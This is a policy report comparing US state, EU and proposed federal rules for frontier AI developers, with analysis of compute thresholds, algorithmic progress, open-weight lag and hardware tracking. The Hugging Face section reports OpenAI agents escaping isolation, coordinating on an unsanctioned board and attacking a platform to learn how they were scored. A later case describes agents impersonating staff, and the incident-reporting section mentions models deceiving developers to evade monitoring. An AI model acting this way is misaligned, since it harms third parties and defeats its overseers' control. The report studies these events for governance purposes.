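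The revenue test is a poor measure of what a developer can afford to build. A start-up can raise $3 billion, spend most of it on computing and stay below the revenue threshold, because investors' money is not revenue. A large company's subsidiary counts as large, but a start-up in which that company holds a minority stake usually does not, because affiliates must be under common control. The test also lags behind growth, so a frontier developer whose sales rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028. A company with no model above the compute threshold has no duties under these laws, however high its revenue.

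Only a handful of models exceed the first threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, today, and analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring. There are probably fewer developers than models, since one company may train several. Crowell & Moring thinks the three states' laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

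Outsiders cannot easily check a developer's compute figure. Developers currently calculate it themselves, much as a university's own committee decides the biosafety level of its laboratories. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether others can verify the answer.

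### Duties of a developer above the compute line only

A developer that crosses only the compute line has a few duties. The heavier ones begin at $500 million.

| Duty | Above the compute line only | Above both lines |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
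| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois, from 2028) | No | Yes |
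| Face the acts' civil penalties for breaking these rules | No | Yes |

The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. It contains almost nothing about safety. The developer posts it on its website and does not have to send the state a copy.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But few events qualify as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a developer's loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined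 as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Only one category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed the definition of a reportable incident late in the process, limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. NIH, by comparison, wants even a potential exposure in a BSL-3 laboratory reported immediately. A start-up could have several alarming near misses with a frontier model without having to report them to any state.

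The last row of the table may matter most. The penalty clauses in all three acts cover only large frontier developers, so a start-up that ignores its duties breaks the law but does not face those fines. It may face other consequences, such as a retaliation suit by a safety employee, which California allows against a frontier developer of any size.

### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, does not provide for a register, licences or inspections. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, every three months, confidential summaries from large developers of the risks from using their own models internally. Developers don't have to tell the office that they have become frontier developers, so it would have to notice missing reports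 without a list of who must file them.

The legislature left smaller developers out of SB 53 on purpose. Its findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is a reasonable aim if the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. But the legislature also accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. SB 53 gives officials few ways to tell when that law is needed. It encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models, and developers below the compute threshold have no reporting duty.

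### New York's register

The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the developer's names, offices, main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details or the model's ownership change.

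The act sets out no grounds on which officials could refuse or cancel a statement, so it creates a register like Britain's notification scheme rather than a licence like select agent registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the code that creates the register, sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act's reporting rules and $3 million for later ones.

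The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but the act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." Illinois copied the phrase. A court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since only those developers have to file.

A new office in New York's financial regulator runs the register. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office had just gained its first full-time employee. The office opened its registration website on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the act nor the state's announcement names a company that has to use the site. A week after the site opened, the state's attorney general announced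 a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The office can write rules and may consider asking for more reports. That could improve what it knows about developers already covered, but the act itself sets the two thresholds for coverage, so changing them would presumably take another vote of the legislature.

### Illinois's audits

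*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law also sets up a register like New York's, with annual renewal, from January 2027. Its requirements for safety frameworks and audits take effect in January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report.

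This audit is the closest any of the three states comes to inspection, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, whereas the Federal Select Agent Program sends its own inspectors. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own safety framework, so a developer that closely follows a weak framework could pass.

### The EU's lower line

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the states' figure, and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

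The figure creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. None of the state laws lets officials designate models below their thresholds. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the market, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

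Much of the information that EU law requires from developers stays with the regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these disclosures to officials with California's public reports. The public may therefore learn more about large developers from California's law, though the European Commission should learn more about small developers from the EU's.

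| Law | Compute line | What officials could count | Register | Licence | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers that file | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Large developers that file | Yes, from January 2027 | No | Private audits, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Models above the line | Yes, of models | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | The Commission can evaluate models |

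*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. It finds that a consensus has since begun to form around having developers write and publish safety frameworks.

### The federal reporting rule that ended in 2025

For about 15 months the US government had its own reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

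The order set a second threshold, a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Like the select agent list, this threshold was tied to a particular hazard. The state laws have no such threshold, and their definition of a foundation model would exclude a model that only designs proteins, however much compute it used.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. While the order was in force, it gave one federal department a reason to know about large models during training, including models their developers never released. GAO had wanted one federal body to have that kind of knowledge about laboratories.

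### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The FRONTIER Act, which has the longest history, grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft's frontier rules with the state laws. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 set duties, including audits and incident reports, that varied with the developer's size, and aimed to replace a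 patchwork of state rules with national standards. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, praised it for focusing on a "handful of companies". The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The licence would cover a model, whereas Canada's pathogen licence covers a laboratory's work from the moment it has the pathogens. If approval is needed only for release, a developer that kept a powerful model for its own use would not have to apply.

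The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is closer to inspection than anything in the state laws. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A power to block a model differs from a licence because the regulator has to know that the model exists and decide to act. A licensing system would also produce a list of applicants. How a bill defines a covered model determines whether the government would learn about smaller developers. The more a bill concentrates on the few largest companies, the less it will add to the information New York and Illinois are about to collect.

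Acting without Congress, the White House task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois requires them.

### Four developers

The four developers below are invented. Each makes its model available in all three states and the EU, and the answers follow the laws as they will stand in January 2027.

| Developer | California | New York and Illinois | European Commission |
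|---|---|---|---|
| Large company: 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $20 billion in revenue | Framework, reports and confidential risk summaries | An entry on each state's register, with reports | Notification and documents |
| Start-up: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $40 million in revenue | A basic report on the start-up's website | The same basic report | Notification and documents |
| Firm adapting an open-weight model with 10²³ FLOP of its own | Nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
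| University group: a biological model using 10²² FLOP | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

By early 2027, New York and Illinois should have the large company's address and the names of its owners, California will have its risk summaries, and the public will be able to read its safety framework. From 2028, an auditor will check whether the company follows the framework.

The start-up has trained a model above the same compute threshold and may have built something just as capable. No state requires it to tell anyone while it is training. If it never releases the model but uses it internally to write software or run experiments, it doesn't have to file the basic report, because that duty begins with release. Only large developers must provide summaries of internal risks. Unless an incident meets the narrow definition, the start-up could lawfully operate a frontier model for years without reporting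 to any of the three states. The Commission would hear from it earlier, because the start-up plans to offer its model in the EU.

The third developer starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change. Suppose the original developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and this firm adds 10²³ through fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. The adapted model's compute total includes the original run, so it comes to about 2.001 × 10²⁶ operations, and the result appears to be a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough compute for a frontier model, and this firm used only about one two-thousandth of the total.

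Illinois's definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It leaves out the phrase about what the person has used, so the firm's position is less certain, but the most likely reading is still that the firm's own training has to reach the threshold. In Europe, Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a firm that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For this model, a third would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, hundreds of times what the firm used.

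The original developer may appear on New York's register, but nothing requires it to know who has downloaded the model's weights. Officials would therefore have no source for a list of firms that had adapted the model.

The state laws do not cover the university group, both because its model uses one ten-thousandth of the compute in the state threshold and because the model is not general-purpose. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The EU's act excludes models built solely for scientific research, and a model this specialised would be unlikely to count as general-purpose anyway. The revoked federal rule would not have covered the group either, because 10²² operations is below its threshold for biological models. Using 5 × 10²³ operations would have crossed that threshold, but the order placed the duty on "companies",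 so it was unclear whether a university would have had to comply.

If the group sends its designs to a laboratory, the rules on pathogens and genetic engineering may apply to the experiments, but officials would not learn through those rules that the model exists.

### Published lists

No authority under these US and EU laws is due to publish a full list of the developers it covers. California has no list. New York and Illinois must publish the names of large developers that have filed, so their lists omit smaller frontier developers and any large developer that fails to file. If a company is missing from New York's list, a reader cannot tell whether it has broken the law or falls below one of the two thresholds, because its training compute may be secret.

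The EU's planned list is broader in that it would include start-ups' models. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. But the list covers models rather than developers, the Commission must protect trade secrets when publishing it, and models below the systemic-risk threshold have to appear only if the Commission designates them. Otherwise, their developers have some duties, such as keeping technical documents, but don't have to notify anyone that they exist.

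China publishes a more complete list, though for a different purpose. Its internet regulator requires many public chatbots and other generative AI services to register before launch, and it names those that have registered. The requirement applies to public services that could influence opinion, regardless of compute or revenue. A small company with a popular chatbot can therefore appear on the list, while a laboratory that trains a biological model for its own research does not have to register it.

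## What developers below the thresholds can build and who would notice

The state laws' focus on large companies makes sense if the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, and so far they mostly have. But models trained with much less computing have been catching up within months, and some biological models need far less computing than any current threshold. Researchers can estimate how many advanced chips a company has bought and roughly where they are, but they have almost no way to notice a firm that downloads a model and adapts it.

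### Models above the lines

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have an estimate above the states' threshold of 10²⁶. Eight others have no numerical estimate. The list ends in mid-2025, so today's total must be higher.

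Most of these estimates are rough, because few developers publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 as high-precision. For many of the others, it estimated compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. On models whose compute it already knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that were probably, but not certainly, below the line.

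Epoch AI searched recent releases from well-known companies, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded open models. This search would miss a developer that trained a large model for its own use and never released it or entered it on a leaderboard. The search of scientific papers for BSL-3 laboratories would likewise miss any laboratory that the papers didn't mention.

The projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a plausible range of 10 to 80. Its middle forecast by 2030 is 235, with a range of 61 to 528. These forecasts exclude adapted versions of existing models and cover only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. Counting only notable models makes little difference near the highest levels of compute, but of the at least 324 models that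 had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, only 156 were notable.

Many more companies can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, than have done one. Anthropic's chief executive said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Those figures suggest that a run at the threshold in 2024 cost roughly $10 million, excluding staff and failed experiments, an amount a well-funded start-up could pay.

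### How fast a fixed line erodes

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so each year they need less computing to train a model to a given level. If that requirement starts at *C*₀ and falls by a factor *g* each year, then

compute needed after *t* years = *C*₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ

time for a tenfold fall = ln(10) ÷ ln(*g*)

With *g* = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. A capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 10²⁵, and about two years later 10²⁴.

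In 2024, the usual value for *g* was 3. Current estimates are mostly higher, but they vary enormously. Anson Ho reviews estimates from 1.1 to 300 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, but takes that range from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable.

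*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the central estimates. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is the more relevant question for a developer below the thresholds.

At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds generally, a small developer gets less from the same advances than a large one. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates its conclusions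 up to 10²³. Epoch AI calculates that they imply a *g* of 2.23 at that scale, before any gains from better data.

| Source | Estimate of *g* | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | About 2.2 | 2.9 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Median about 10 | 1 year |
| Epoch AI | Best guess 10, range 2 to 50 | 1 year, range 7 months to 3.3 years |
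| MIRI | About 60 | 7 months |

Ho's best guess seems the most reasonable estimate, with very wide margins. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With *g* = 10, another developer could match that capability while staying below the states' threshold after about eight months, and below the EU's after about 20. With *g* = 3, those times become 18 months and three and a half years.

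Individual models give more direct evidence. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and publishes compute estimates for some of the models it scores.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
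| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Part of that gap may exist because Grok 4's training run was unusually wasteful, since GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both with about 11 times Kimi's compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. If the estimate for Kimi K2.5 is too low, an error of less than a factor of two could put the model above the EU's threshold. Putting it above the states' threshold would take an error of a factor of 17, which is much less likely.

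By the same estimates, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model, was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute. A threshold based on compute alone could therefore miss a leading model from a leading company.

### The price of using a model

A more widely quoted figure is that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year. It comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

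This is the cost of having a finished model answer questions, not of training it. The cheap answers in the science example came from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, so they show that a very large company had cut its prices. They aren't evidence that a small company could have trained an equivalent model. The two costs can even move in opposite directions. Training a small model for much longer than usual raises training compute, but a developer may do it because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

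Prices also depend on chips, competition and profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability before rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower overall fall, of 5 to 10 times a year, and put the contribution of more efficient algorithms at about threefold. Setting *g* to 13 would give a tenfold fall in 11 months, which is coincidentally close to the result from Ho's best guess.

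The price of running a model also affects the danger, because when a capable model is free to download, that price determines how many people can afford to use it heavily.

### How much warning large developers give

Pilz, Heim and Brown set out the main argument for concentrating on large developers in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes more efficient, more developers can reach any given capability, but every developer can also do more with the same budget. The developers with the most computing power therefore tend to reach each new capability first. If they test for dangers and share what they find, governments have some time to build defences before the capability spreads.

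In 2023 nobody knew how long that warning would last. Researchers now measure something close to it, the lag between the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability in the first months of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, is a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability.

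The general figure for how far open models lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Developers may have tuned some open models to do well on the public tests.

Even ten months is rarely enough for a legislature to pass a law and bring it into force, though a software company can fix a serious flaw in that time. Defenders may not be able to use all of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

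The companies that make the leading open-weight models are not small. A start-up with 20 staff could not train GLM-5.3, but it can download the model and build on it. The lag is therefore a fair measure of when smaller developers can start using a capability.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", shortens the warning further. In one early example, described by Epoch AI, a student kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and took 3% of the compute to train. A count of the student's own training compute would leave out the work that went into the teacher. Still, distillation fits Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument fairly well, because somebody has to train the teacher first, so the warning still comes from the same people.

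Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into a training threshold because it doesn't count towards training compute. Yet today's models often do better on a hard problem when they have longer to work on it. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A run at the limit of 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

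Large developers can also buy far more of this computation than small ones, so they should usually keep their lead. But a small group that spends heavily on one narrow problem might solve it first, because the large developers may not have tried it.

### Biological AI tools

The argument is weakest for biological AI tools. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. A university group can build a leading tool in its own speciality with a small fraction of that compute. If it does, there may be no larger developer that reached the same capability earlier and could have warned others.

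Most AI-enabled biological tools serve medicine and basic research. In the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed them by how much they could help someone cause harm and how easy they were to obtain. The index placed a minority in its group of greatest concern, and many of those were openly available. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) that biological capabilities once confined to state programs are reaching new groups because of AI-enabled design, together with cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation.

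Making and testing a design still takes skill, equipment and a laboratory, but in the United States that laboratory may fall outside every federal biosafety program.

Lowering the general compute threshold enough to cover these tools would also cover thousands of harmless models. The separate threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order was a better approach. Even that threshold might have missed some tools, since a model's training data and purpose are better indicators of its danger than its size.

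### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious publicly known incident of 2026 began at a company well above the revenue line. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

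The break-in supports the decision to put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. A universal register would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was already well known. It also happened during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late.

The attack on a major platform by OpenAI's agents cannot show that small developers are safer, just as accidents at famous laboratories are weak evidence about obscure ones. OpenAI runs far more agents than a start-up does, and an attack involving such a well-known company was certain to draw investigators. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a smaller case from October 2026, in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs. Nobody obtained private data. Trajectory Labs is not among the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of large models,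 and it came to notice because Epoch AI published a report on the incident.

### Chips, power and buildings

A large training run needs a lot of hardware, and hardware leaves records. The number of chips is

chips = training compute ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

Suppose a run lasts 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The chip figures roughly match Nvidia's H100, which developers have used widely since 2023. With newer chips, the same run would need fewer chips and less total power.

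| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | Chip suppliers, the electricity company, analysts with satellite images |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | Chip suppliers or a cloud company |
| 10²³ | 32 | 45 kilowatts | A cloud company, if the developer rents the chips |
| 10²² | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts | Probably nobody |

Outsiders are already good at tracking the hardware for the first row. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's specialised AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. It also estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which is in Tennessee. Analysts can follow the construction of such sites in satellite images and planning records, and the sites' owners could not easily hide them. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing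 Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

A satellite image may show that a building has enough cooling equipment for 32,000 chips, but not whether the owner is training a new model, answering customers' questions or renting space to a dozen tenants. A cloud company is much better placed to identify a developer because it knows which customer used how many chips and for how long. The federal duty to report very large clusters ended when President Biden's order was revoked.

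Even careful tracking misses some hardware. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal sales records, and that governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips in military sites. Developers might also learn to spread one large run over many small sites linked by the internet. Internet companies could look for the resulting traffic, but a skilled developer might be able to disguise it.

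The last two rows of the table show the run sizes that the hypothetical adapting firm and university group needed. Thirty-two chips fit in a small server room and draw about as much power as 40 American homes. A developer using so few chips has no reason to build anything an outsider would notice.

### Copied and adapted models

A developer that starts from someone else's model leaves even less trace. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files for a leading open-weight model take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

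AISI explains that the release of an open-weight model cannot be undone, because people can remove its safeguards, pass copies on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. By publishing the weights, the developer also gives up the ability to watch for misuse and ban users, which developers of closed models keep. AISI also lists benefits of open models. A hospital or a business can run one without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can do safety studies that require access to the weights.

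A platform like Hugging Face can count a model's downloads, but people can copy each download any number of times. The users and victims of a dangerous adaptation are probably best able to notice it. A government could ask hosting platforms about the adapted models that people upload, but it would not learn about models that a firm adapted and kept to itself.

Neither of Epoch AI's counts includes adapted versions, because there are too many to track. Barnett would treat a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it only became harmful after someone modified it. On that view, the best time to act is before the original developer publishes the weights, because afterwards the regulator would have to find every copy.

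### What should trigger oversight

In 2024 the debate was mainly over whether compute was a sensible trigger. Heim and Koessler defended it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter, because a developer can calculate it before training begins and it relates at least roughly to what the finished model can do. They wanted regulators to use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to rely on it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. Hooker replied that year, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds were likely to fail. Hooker preferred thresholds that moved over time, alongside other measures of risk.

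The evidence since then favours Hooker's criticism of fixed compute thresholds. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were both strong models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gains from using more compute when running a model were only beginning to show in 2024. Heim and Koessler's more modest claim has held up better. Compute is still an easy way to identify most of the leading developers, provided that regulators do not treat everything below the threshold as safe.

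It is also unclear whether a moving threshold should rise or fall. Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to raise the threshold or cope with a large number of models. Its middle forecast has only 11 notable models in 2030 using more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, so a threshold set at that fraction would keep the regulator's work manageable. But it would also exempt developers whose models were as capable as ones the law used to cover. To keep covering the same capability as training requires less compute, the threshold would have to fall, and the number of developers above it would grow even faster.

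In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. A measure such as annual spending on AI research and development would determine which companies were covered, and the rules would apply to a covered company's whole operation. This would deal with a model like GPT-5, because the rules would cover OpenAI whatever the size of its latest training run. Spending is a better test than revenue because it would catch a well-funded start-up with few sales. But the proposal deliberately leaves out small developers, so officials would know no more about them than they do now.

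Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that developers of large models give the government basic information about them, so that officials could see what was being built before deciding how to regulate it. No US state had such a register at the time. The new ones in New York and Illinois will cover only the large companies that officials could already name.

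A register with a lower compute threshold would be small enough to run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have had about a dozen entries in mid-2025, even if it had covered every known developer in the world. At 10²³ FLOP, it might have had several hundred models, still fewer than the 1,052 pathogen licences that Canada administers. It would add the start-up from the earlier example and, if they offered their models in the United States, most makers of leading open-weight models. Covering the university's biological model would require a separate criterion. So would covering the firm that adapts an existing model, unless the register counted the compute used to train the original model, in which case thousands of harmless businesses might also have to register.

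Barnett discusses a far stricter system, in which governments ban training above a set line, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the line easier to get round. The restriction on research follows from the arithmetic of *g*. If training keeps needing fewer chips, inspectors have to watch ever smaller groups of them, and the system fails once a single consumer chip is enough. For now, Barnett recommends only that governments act soon to keep the option of restraint open, while chips are concentrated and doing so costs fairly little. Barnett also accepts that such close monitoring is less useful to governments that rely on legal liability or on companies' own reports, as the state laws largely do.
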